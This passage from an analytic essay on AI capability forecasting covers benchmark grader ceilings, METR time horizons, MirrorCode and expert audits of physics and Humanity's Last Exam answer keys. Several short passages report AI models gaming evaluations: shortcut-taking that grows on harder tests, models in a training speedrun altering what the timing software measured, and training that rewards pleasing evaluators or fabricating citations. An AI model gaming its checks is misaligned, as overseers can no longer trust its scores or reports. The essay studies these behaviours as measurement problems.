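The effect on forecasts depends on whether the test stays the same. Ren and colleagues found that weaker models were more likely to take shortcuts. On a fixed test, this raises early scores more than later ones, which flattens the curve and moves the forecast date later. But shortcuts also became more common on harder problems, rising from 2.2% on ordinary problems to 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, so switching to harder tests increases undeserved credit.

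### Research ideas before and after someone tried them

A reviewer's approval of a research proposal is easy to check in principle, because someone can carry out the research. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* for ideas about how to prompt language models. In their earlier study, 79 expert reviewers had rated ideas from human researchers and from an AI system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the AI ideas had scored higher. The new study then randomly assigned one idea to each of 43 researchers; 19 of the ideas came from humans and 24 from the AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours carrying out their ideas, and each wrote a short paper about the results. Then 58 experts reviewed the papers and code without knowing where the ideas came from.

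| Rating, from 1 to 10 | Human ideas before | AI ideas before | Human ideas after | AI ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 5.4 | 4.0 | 3.4 |

The AI ideas lost their lead on every measure and ended up slightly behind. With only 43 projects, that final deficit could be due to chance. But the AI ideas' ratings also fell more than the human ideas' did, and that difference is much less likely to be due to chance because it was statistically significant on all four measures. On effectiveness, for example, the AI ideas lost 1.9 points and the human ideas lost almost nothing.

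The reviewers' comments suggest why. When they read only the proposals, they often assumed the method would work. Once they had results, they noticed weak performance, missing comparisons with other methods and heavy computing requirements. Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the difference, since reviewers gave both groups similar ratings for code quality and faithfulness to the original idea. The researchers had replaced planned human evaluations with automatic ones in six of the AI projects, but leaving those out didn't change the result.

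This supports the sceptics, because experts saw a lead that disappeared in testing. But it doesn't show that forecasts based on such ratings would be early. That would happen only if reviewers overrated each new model by more than the last, and Si and colleagues tested only one model, from 2024. Research on prompting is also a narrow field, where an idea can sound clever and then make no difference.

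### How fast developers thought they were

People can also misjudge AI's effect on their own work. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, ran a randomised trial for METR. Sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each task. The developers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had reduced it by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Outside experts also predicted reductions, of 39% among economists and 38% among machine learning researchers.

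The slowdown is out of date for current AI tools. The trial covered tools from February to June 2025, and METR started another in August with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), Becker, Rush and colleagues report that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new ones took 4% less (range 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include no effect.

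The true gains were probably larger, because many of the tasks where AI helped most never entered the trial. Between 30% and 50% of the developers told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Other developers refused to take part, although a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably contributed. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models bring a "material acceleration" and that this kind of trial has become unreliable. The earlier trial, from 2025, is still good evidence that people can believe in gains that aren't there.

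A design that gives everyone the same task avoids both problems. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight working hours to make a program for training AI models run faster, and METR randomly gave them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, making them 1.8 times as fast. Running time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, and participants couldn't hold back the tasks that suited AI best. The study was a small pilot, and because it compared two AI models, it can't show how much faster people work with either model than without AI.

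Self-reports are still hard to trust. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers early in the year. Depending on the question, the median respondent said AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, and the median reported speedup was threefold. METR looked more closely at seven people who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could examine public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

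Counting output can also exaggerate progress. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 companies and found that AI made programmers more productive at coding, but that only part of this gain carried through to finished software. With AI agents, review became the bottleneck, as reviews took longer and a larger share of the code needed revision. Yet a real gain can remain even after adjusting sharply downward. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that this means each researcher's output more than doubled, assuming that the code is as good and as concise as before.

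Top scores don't guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its capabilities index. But a single pass mark can hide progress below it as well as above it, so all six could fail even if the newest had come much closer to passing than the oldest.

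### Who has to prove what

A flat score alone can't show whether systems have stopped improving or have surpassed their graders. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, makes this precise:

$$\frac{P(\text{hidden} \mid \text{flat})}{P(\text{stalled} \mid \text{flat})} = \frac{P(\text{hidden})}{P(\text{stalled})} \times \frac{P(\text{flat} \mid \text{hidden})}{P(\text{flat} \mid \text{stalled})}$$

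Progress is "hidden" if it continues above the grader's level and "stalled" if it has stopped. If a flat score is almost certain in both cases, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so a flat score barely changes the odds between them, whether it lasts one year or ten.

A falling score doesn't refute the idea either, because a system that corrects its graders' mistakes loses points. Flat and falling scores are both compatible with a system being "superhuman but unrecognisable", so the claim needs support from a prediction about something other than the score. In Manheim's cancer-scan example, researchers could write down in advance how much more often visible tumours should appear in patients the system flags than in similar patients it clears, and then count the cases in each group.

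Sceptics need evidence of their own, because "it only looks better" can explain any rising score. Naboulsi's study shows how such an explanation can fail when tested. If training had taught models to invent citations because fake citations earn rewards, fabrication should have risen most where it was most tempting. Naboulsi registered that prediction before questioning any model, and it failed. With twelve model versions, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size. Naboulsi added three more versions, which raised the chance to 83%, and still found no such effect. Although fabrication rose greatly overall, Naboulsi's verdict on whether chasing rewards caused it was "possibly, but not proven".

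The burden of proof also doesn't settle what number a forecaster should use. A forecaster who extends the recorded scores unchanged because hidden progress is unproven has in effect assumed that there is none. That assumption may be reasonable, but it affects the predicted date as much as any other.

### When unseen gains turn out to be real

A gain can be real before anyone can confirm it, as the corrected answer key for the word-sense test showed. Someone with better access may also be able to see gains that the public can't check. METR studied internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers can't repeat the analysis. Even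 METR was left with some doubt, since much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks.

A single score can include both real and illusory gains. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes a contest to speed up the training of an image recognition program. The timing software recorded improvements of 22.0% for Claude Fable, 22.9% for Opus 4.8 and 23.4% for GPT-5.5, though Fable was measured against a different baseline from the other two. All three had made changes that affected what the software measured. Fable had also found a faster method that set a new record, while the other two struggled to make real progress. Dismissing all three results because of the cheating would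 have meant missing Fable's real improvement.

The evidence from later checks probably favours the sceptics too much. People use or publish work that graders approve, so its flaws can be found later, but they discard work that graders reject and seldom learn that some of it was good. Si and colleagues partly avoided this problem by assigning ideas at random instead of choosing those with the best ratings. Ratings before and after the research were only weakly related in most cases, so reviewers were poor at spotting both the better and the worse ideas. These studies also can't show that most unchecked gains are illusory, because none of them took a random sample of such gains.

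Which error is larger may depend on what developers reward. Wen and colleagues repeated their experiment with a perfect reward that credited models only for correct answers and for programs that passed every test. Correctness rose this time, but evaluators' approval rose only slightly or fell. On the reading questions, the training had rewarded the right choice but not a persuasive explanation, so evaluators often said they were unsure. A forecast based on approval would have been too late for these models, whereas it would have been too early for the ones trained to please evaluators.

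## The argument that a shortage of hard tasks matters more than weak graders

METR's time horizon, probably the trend that AI forecasters cite most, comes mainly from software tasks that programs mark as passed or failed, so it makes little difference to the score whether experts underrate or overrate AI work. On this view, such a measure stops working when AI systems can complete the longest tasks in the set and nobody has written longer ones. Evaluators can see this coming, warn forecasters about it, and fix it by building more tasks.

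### How METR estimates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the time horizon, partly because ordinary benchmarks saturated too quickly to compare models as far apart as GPT-2 and o1. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is measured. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, or an expert's estimate where METR has no reliable times. An AI system then attempts every task several times. A program scores the attempts, and METR's staff check suspicious passes for cheating and rescore them.

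METR then fits a curve for each system, which one can write as:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon $h$ is the task length at which the chance of success is 50%. To estimate $h$, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than $h$, including some that the system usually fails.

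### Running out of long tasks

By early 2026, METR had few tasks left that were hard for the best models. In January, it published a note by one of the original study's main authors, who warned that the suite lacked tasks longer than two hours. An expanded suite of 228 tasks came out the same month, but METR already called it "nearly saturated" in its progress report for December to February.

The shortage of hard tasks made the time horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the model's 12-hour horizon. If horizons double every four months, that interval covers more than a year of progress. The suite had 19 tasks estimated to take more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Cotra, who works at METR, did not take the 12-hour figure literally but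 thought the model's success on those 14 tasks was hard to dismiss.

METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. According to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*, METR estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were 16 hours or longer.

A rough calculation shows that five tasks give little information about a system's time horizon. Suppose each task takes 20 hours and $\beta$ is 0.6, about the value that METR's figures imply for Opus 4.6. A system with a horizon of 8.5 hours would succeed on 37% of its attempts, and one with a horizon of 55 hours on 65%. Over five tasks, the expected numbers of successes are 1.9 and 3.2. The shorter tasks also give some information, but only if the curve has the shape METR assumes.

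The narrower interval for Mythos Preview doesn't mean that its horizon is known more precisely than Opus 4.6's. METR computes these intervals by resampling the tasks it has, which can't make up for the tasks it lacks. METR therefore told forecasters that the score was censored, by giving only a lower bound and warning against extrapolating from numbers in this range. Word-sense researchers went years without such a warning about their test.

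METR also used longer tasks to resume measuring a trend that its old suite could no longer measure, as this argument says evaluators can, and it didn't need a better grader. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports results from an updated set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish keeps doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

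But the update came more than six months after METR added the 16-hour warning to its page on May 8. At one doubling every 3.6 months, horizons would have more than tripled in that time.

### Why long tasks are hard to make

Timing people on long tasks is expensive. If three professionals each complete a 160-hour task, METR pays for 480 hours of skilled work and gets one data point on task length. Twenty such tasks would take 9,600 hours, or nearly five working years, not counting attempts by people who give up. METR's staff spent several researcher-years collecting even an incomplete set of human times for the existing suite. They say there are other obstacles besides money.

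Models also improve while the tasks are being built. People who spend a year building a suite have to aim it at systems three doublings ahead, and they can easily guess wrong.

It is also unclear what would count as a very long task. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Cotra points out that much long work can be divided in this way. Nobody can usefully split up an hour spent debugging one failing test, since each step depends on the one before. But in a month-long software project, one person can build the checkout page while another builds the inventory system, and the project may go better as a result. Projects that take years nearly always break down into smaller ones. One of Cotra's colleagues therefore suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need.

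Work that can't be split up is often also hard to put in a test because it involves other people. The METR note says that most months-long tasks require people to work together, whereas every task in the suite was self-contained and none included a conversation with a manager or client. The note concludes that a three-year horizon has no settled meaning, because it could describe a system that replaces an employee completely or one that needs the same feedback an employee would get.

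Evaluators can extend a suite from tasks that take hours to tasks that take weeks, but they may not be able to keep extending it in the same way, because beyond some point they would be measuring something other than task length.

### MirrorCode

MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding test, doesn't require timing people, because the original program serves as the standard, however large it is. According to Epoch AI, a computer runs the new program on hundreds or thousands of test cases and compares its output with the original's, character by character. About a third of the cases stay hidden while the AI system is working on the task, so it can't pass by storing a table of answers. Epoch AI also told AI agents to try to cheat, and none succeeded under the current rules.

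One of the 25 programs is gotree, a bioinformatics toolkit with about 16,000 lines of code. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Claude Opus 4.7 took 14 hours and cost $251. The best AI versions passed all but one of the 2,001 tests, failing on an obscure command for editing dates. MirrorCode counts a task as solved only if every test passes, so these versions officially failed. Epoch AI's summary still describes the task as solved, which seems fair.

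MirrorCode has no timed human attempts, so nobody can place its results precisely on METR's scale, as the estimate of 2 to 17 weeks shows.

AI systems had mastered many of MirrorCode's early tasks before its release, but the harder ones have remained unsolved for longer. *MirrorCode* (Rein, 2026) announced preliminary results on April 10, and the full version followed in June. The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that Opus 4.7 led with 56% and that every model failed the most complex tasks. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that those tasks would take an engineer weeks to months.

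Long tasks need large computing budgets too. One MirrorCode attempt ran for 19 days and cost $2,600, while many coding benchmarks allow $1 to $10 per task. On such a small budget, a system might fail a long task it could finish with a larger one, and its score would stop rising even though the grader and the tasks were good enough.

Some of the success may come from memorisation, because most of the 25 programs are public and models have probably seen their code in training. Epoch AI's screen found no sign of memorisation for several programs that models rebuilt, and it found signs for some that they failed to rebuild. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain most of the results, though Epoch AI can't rule out that it helped.

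### Errors at the edge can flatter the best models

A suite that is running out of hard tasks may overstate the best models' time horizons, though one might expect it to understate them. METR examined the problem in a March 2026 note, when Opus 4.6 had the longest horizon on record.

METR found that 80% of individual human timings fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates fall within a factor of four. The tasks listed as longest are therefore likely to include many whose length METR has overestimated, because an overestimate moves a task up the list. A model that solves a task listed at 20 hours may have solved one whose true length is 10 hours.

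To estimate how much errors in the task lengths matter, METR added more random errors, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to a suite with no errors. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about 7 hours and 40 minutes. Overall, METR guesses that correcting the lengths would lower the top horizons by about 30%, but it couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% cut.

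A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered recent horizons by only 10% to 15%.

The errors had little effect on models before Opus 4.5, so they would tend to make forecasts early. A 30% cut is about half a doubling, or two months at the recent pace, and a 60% cut is closer to five months.

Other reasonable analysis choices also lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6. Without the publicly available tasks, its horizon was 7 hours and 11 minutes. When METR counted every task shorter than 15 minutes as solved, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though this credited the model with more successes than it had. Failures on trivial tasks had made the fitted curve too shallow, which lengthened the estimated horizon. All these figures lie inside the original interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

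Some corrections raise the estimated horizons. METR ignores people who tried a task and failed, but a failed attempt suggests that the task takes longer than the successful times indicate. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that counting these people raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis, so the trend looks much more reliable than any one model's horizon. But ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people. If it had, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and the trend could be steeper than it appears.

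Equal steps on METR's scale also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who saw time horizons double quickly over the easier range could overestimate later progress.

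### When a long task needs a judge

Those who believe that graders hide progress can reasonably reply that MirrorCode works because there is already a finished program to compare with. Most work that takes people months has no such program, and no software can check whether a research plan was wise or a product was worth building. As evaluators move on to longer and more realistic work, they need people to judge it, so the shortage of tasks becomes a problem with graders.

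METR's experience supports this argument. The organization says on its time horizons page that algorithms often can't score success in real jobs, and that AI performance drops substantially when METR grades the work as a whole instead of with a program. Newsroom America reports that one task in the November update was to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's researchers scored the models' designs and considered none of them useful. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on this kind of work to remain hard to establish.

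A defender of the task-shortage view could answer that long projects can be split into shorter pieces, which programs can check. Cotra takes this possibility seriously, because if systems can reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could manage a project while others do the parts. But Cotra doubts this would fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might take two months. Whether someone has divided a project well is also a matter of judgement, so the hardest part would still need a human grader.

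In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, the three measures that show faster progress mostly cover programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check automatically and developers can train models directly on such tasks. Adding longer tasks of the same kind wouldn't show whether progress has also sped up in other work.

However, a task can require human judges even when models haven't surpassed them. METR's researchers design evaluations for a living, and they found the models' attempts worse than what they need. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The researchers may have overlooked good work, but a grader ceiling is a less natural explanation when the work falls short of the graders' own standard. Their ratings have also risen. A year earlier, they rated the best models "clearly below the bar" for designing evaluations, and they rate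 newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". For this task, at least, human judges could still see the improvement in late 2026, though a scale of a few verbal grades gives forecasters very little to extrapolate from.

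## What happens when experts re-mark answers and rank strong systems

Researchers can check two predictions of the argument that scores hide progress. If graders mark good work wrong, experts who re-mark rejected answers should find many correct ones. Graders should also get worse at ranking systems as those systems improve, if they can't follow work above their own level. Physicists checked the first prediction in 2026 by re-marking AI answers on six tests. Studies of office work, medical notes and AI judges are relevant to the second.

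Physics had looked unusually hard for AI. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored 47.3% on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam and 32.3% on CritPt, a set of 70 research-level challenges. As Sous (2026) writes in *Is Physics Dead?*, such scores suggest that AI has yet to reach even graduate level. Yet physicists who used the models in their own work often thought much more highly of them.

### Re-marking six physics tests

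Sous helped lead the audit reported in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*. The auditors were faculty members and graduate researchers, nearly all at Yale University. Three of the six tests, UGPhysics, PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, take their questions from existing exercises and exams or are of similar difficulty. Experts wrote original questions for the other three, the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE-Physics), CMT-Benchmark (on the theory of condensed matter, such as magnets and superconductors) and CritPt.

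For each case, an auditor first looked for an error in the answer key. If there was none, the auditor checked the model's answer. A correct answer that the test's grader had rejected counted as a marking error, and a wrong answer counted as a model error.

| Test | Answer-key errors | Marking errors | Model errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 18 | 3 | 1 |
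| HLE-Physics | 86 | 4 | 8 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 30 | unknown | 2 |
| CritPt | 21 | unknown | 5 |

On the first three tests, 148 of the 152 cases were not the model's fault. The auditors couldn't count marking errors on the last two tests because they had no record of which answers the original graders had rejected.

One PHYBench question shows how crude some graders are. Three identical balls touch on a smooth surface with a rope around them, and a fourth ball rests on top. The question asks for the tension in the rope if each ball weighs $P$. The model's answer and the official answer are the same:

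$$\frac{P}{3\sqrt{6}} = \frac{\sqrt{6}\,P}{3 \times 6} = \frac{\sqrt{6}}{18}P$$

PHYBench's program compares the structure of the two expressions and gives more credit the less one has to be changed to match the other. It gave the model's answer, on the left, a score of zero.

A grader like this can also distort rankings by penalising models for how they write their answers. Before the audit, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led GPT-5.6-Sol on PHYBench by 46.5% to 26.5%. Afterwards the two were practically tied, at 89.9% and 90.2%.

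UGPhysics had far fewer marking errors, probably because its grader includes an AI judge that can recognise equivalent expressions. The team had also replaced the test's original judge, a 2024 model, with a newer one before the audit.

Many answer-key errors were simple too. One question in Humanity's Last Exam requires the ratio of two quantities, each of the form $1 - \cos\theta$. A cosine is never more than 1, so the ratio can't be negative, but the official answer is $-\sqrt{2}$. Whoever wrote it derived the right expression and then made an arithmetic mistake. A PRISM-Physics question requires the time an electron takes to reach a detector, but gives neither a distance nor a speed. The model replied that it was impossible to tell, and lost the point because the key's answer is 33 nanoseconds.

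These cases support the claim that low scores can hide correct work, but not that experts can't recognise work better than their own. The auditors were human experts, and they recognised the correct answers once they looked. Those answers had scored low because the answer keys were carelessly written and the grading programs were crude.

The auditors could also still find the model's mistakes. In all four attempts at one problem, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly worked out three numbers, 48, 16 and 128, but then added their reciprocals when the question asked for the sum of the numbers.

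### How much of the rise is real

The score increases are harder to interpret than the error counts, because the questions changed between the two measurements. On four tests, the auditors checked only questions the model had failed and left out the flawed ones. On CMT-Benchmark and CritPt, they checked questions whether or not the model had failed them, and repaired most of the flawed ones.

The last column of this table applies a deliberately harsh rule, which counts every question missing from the second measurement as a failure.

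| Test | Questions before | Questions after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after | After, if missing questions count as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100 | 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| PRISM-Physics | 100 | 74 | 13.0% | 94.6% | 70.0% |
| UGPhysics | 100 | 82 | 83.0% | 92.1% | 75.5% |
| HLE-Physics | 202 | 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% | 45.2% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50 | 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% | 85.5% |
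| CritPt | 70 | 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% | 67.5% |

On PHYBench and PRISM-Physics, the score rises a lot even under the harsh rule, because better marking turned rejected answers into accepted ones. On HLE-Physics and UGPhysics, it falls slightly under that rule. The model didn't get more questions right on those two tests, and its percentage rose without the rule only because the auditors removed questions.

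Removing a question with a wrong answer key is reasonable, and the model often answered such questions correctly. But removing flawed questions only from the failures exaggerates the improvement. Suppose a system passes 50 of 100 questions, and 20 questions are flawed, half of them among the passes. Removing all 20 leaves 40 passes out of 80, which is still 50%. An auditor who looks only at the failures removes 10 questions, and the score becomes 50 out of 90, or 56%.

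The result for HLE-Physics therefore depends heavily on whether 86 questions were flawed. Two people reviewed 196 of the 250 failures on the four tests, and they disagreed about 56, which went to a third reviewer. Most of these disagreements were over whether the answer key or the marking was at fault. The reviewers disagreed about whether the model was at fault in only 22 cases, or 11% of those with two reviews. The reviewers were PhD students who also saw an AI-written preliminary review, which may have made them more lenient towards the model.

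CMT-Benchmark gives the cleanest comparison. The auditors checked all 50 questions, kept 49, and used the same marking method before and after the audit. GPT-5.6-Sol's score still rose by 26 points. Most of that gain came from repairs to the wording or the official answers, such as stating an assumption the question had left out. These repairs involved some judgement, but the auditors aimed not to make the physics easier.

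### CritPt and its revision

CritPt's makers keep the official answers secret, and their grading server returns only an overall score. This prevents leaks but also stops outsiders from finding mistakes in the answers, so the auditors solved the challenges themselves. They had enough specialists to cover 56 of the 70, left out two they couldn't repair, and scored the model on the remaining 54.

Flawed wording explains only a small part of the rise from 32.3% to 87.5%. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% on the original wording of the 56 challenges when graded against the auditors' own answers. The auditors attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation and suspect that CritPt's grader made errors like those on PHYBench, but they couldn't confirm this without the official answers.

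The auditors also let GPT-5.6-Sol use tools. According to Artificial Analysis' *CritPt Benchmark*, the original scores come from runs without an agent harness, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. But Gemini 3.1 Pro had no tools in either test, and its score still rose from 17.7% to 54.6%, or to 42% if the missing challenges count as failures. Tools are therefore unlikely to be the main reason scores rose.

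The auditors' answers could also contain mistakes. Each challenge had only one reviewer, who could use AI as long as they checked the results. If an AI assistant led a reviewer to the same wrong answer as the model, the model's answer would be marked correct. This is less worrying in light of a separate check, in which Anthropic had experts correct 31 of the problem statements and its Claude Fable 5.1 scored 88.4% on the corrected test, though that check used a different set of questions and a different judge.

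CritPt's makers have since released a revised version, v2. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* lists a hard subset of v2 among the tests in its main index. The best score on the original version is now 35.7%, by Claude Fable 5.2, up from 28.6% for Fable 5. A forecaster who extended that trend would think AI was still far from solving most of the challenges, although the audit suggests it can already solve most of them. The grader would make that forecast late, as expected if grader ceilings hide progress, but only for as long as forecasters kept using the original version.

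Correcting the answers also brought the tests close to a task ceiling. GPT-5.6-Sol now scores around 90% on five of the six, so they have few hard questions left. Physics still has plenty of harder problems. The team tried AI agents on several open problems in theoretical physics, using methods that had worked in mathematics, and the agents didn't fully solve any. This fits the view that a shortage of hard tasks matters most, because correcting the grader revealed that shortage but didn't fix it.

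### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several teams have audited the 2,500 questions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), and the error rates they found differ widely. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports on a check by FutureHouse, a company that builds AI tools for scientific research. FutureHouse counted a chemistry or biology answer as flawed if published research contradicted it, and found that about 29% were. Scale AI, one of the two organisations behind the exam, then checked a health-focused subset and found that 18% of answers were flawed, or 25% under a rule closer to FutureHouse's.

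*HLE-Verified* used a stricter standard on all 2,500 questions. Its reviewers accepted 668 as they were, revised 1,143 and couldn't settle the other 689. Some revisions corrected only the worked solution, which has no effect on scores, so not all of the 1,143 revised questions had wrong official answers. In the Yale-led audit, the 86 flawed physics questions were 43% of the text-only total. The true share could be higher, since nobody checked the questions the model had passed.

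These rates differ partly because the teams checked different subjects and defined errors differently. Even the lowest rate is high enough to distort scores near the top of the exam. Humanity's Last Exam isn't unusual in having many errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that a June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of that test's problems.

Hard tests are particularly prone to errors in the answer key. According to The Decoder, reviewers of Humanity's Last Exam spent only a few minutes on each question and didn't have to check the answer fully. Test makers also look for questions that current models fail, and a model that answers correctly appears to fail if the key is wrong. If 5% of candidate questions have wrong keys, and models fail all of those but only 20% of the rest, then about 21% of the questions in a test made from the failures will have wrong keys.

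The 689 unsettled questions are the closest these audits come to a real grader ceiling. *HLE-Verified* put a question in this group when its experts still disagreed, or when settling it would have taken unusual assumptions, outside sources or knowledge that the team lacked. A better answer to one of these questions might well go unrecognised, but many of them may be too vague to have a right answer for graders to miss.

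### Errors that cost every model about the same

Wrong keys flatten a trend only if they cost stronger systems more than weaker ones. The results of *HLE-Verified* show no sign of that.

| Model | Original exam | Corrected exam | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 7.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 7.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 8.8 |
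| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 8.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 11.5 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 9.1 |

The two best models gained slightly less than the others, and correcting the exam didn't reverse the order of any two models. Similarly, corrections to CMT-Benchmark raised GPT-5.6-Sol's score by 26 points and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B's by 27, although Qwen started at only 27.5%.

Grading errors that lower every system's score equally still make a forecast somewhat late. If they lower every score by nine points, the recorded score reaches 50% only when the corrected score is 59%. The delay is the time systems take to gain those nine points, and it doesn't grow from year to year.

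Wrong keys hide progress mainly near the top of a test. That would explain why this result seems to conflict with the word-sense test, where a better key widened the gap between GPT-5.5 and older systems. Word-sense systems had been near the top for years, while the best model in this table scored only 40% on the original exam.

### What expert agreement says about rankings

Re-marking works for questions with a right answer. For reports, designs and other open-ended work, graders usually compare two pieces and choose the better one. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* uses this method on GDPval, OpenAI's set of real work tasks from 44 occupations. Graders don't know which system produced which piece, and each system's rating is based on many comparisons. The ratings have no upper limit, so a better system can always rate higher, as long as graders can tell that its work is better.

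OpenAI's reported agreement rates for GDPval are 71% between two human experts and 66% between an expert and its automated grader. Guessing would produce 50%. If each expert picks the better piece with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent, then they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.71$$

This gives a $p$ of about 0.82, so an expert would be right in roughly five comparisons out of six. By the same reasoning, the automated grader would be right about 75% of the time. Both figures are too high if graders make the same mistakes as each other, as the experts on website experiments did.

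Graders can still rank systems despite errors of this size, because random mistakes average out over hundreds of comparisons, but the errors make strong systems look closer together than they are. If graders are right 82% of the time no matter how much better one answer is, a system whose work is always better than its rival's will win only 82% of comparisons. In practice, graders probably make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

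For forecasts, it matters most whether agreement falls as systems improve. A constant error rate understates differences by about the same amount every year, while a rising one flattens the trend. A single pair of agreement rates can't show whether the error rate is rising. It also can't show whether experts disagree because they miss real differences or because the two pieces are equally good.

### Medical notes that became too good for their rubrics

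*Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) tracked agreement across seven versions of Hyperscribe, an AI system that listens to medical appointments and updates the patient's record. For each of 823 cases, two clinicians each independently wrote a rubric for judging Hyperscribe's notes. Each version produced ten notes per case, and an AI model scored them against both rubrics.

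The researchers then compared the two resulting rankings of the ten notes using Kendall's tau:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones. Ten notes make 45 pairs. Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.55 means the rubrics put about 35 pairs in the same order and about 10 in opposite orders.

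As the notes improved, the two clinicians' rubrics ranked them less similarly. For the first four versions, the median score was about 84% and the typical tau between the rubrics was 0.47 to 0.57. For the last three, which used newer AI models, the median score was about 95% and the typical tau was 0.38 to 0.43.

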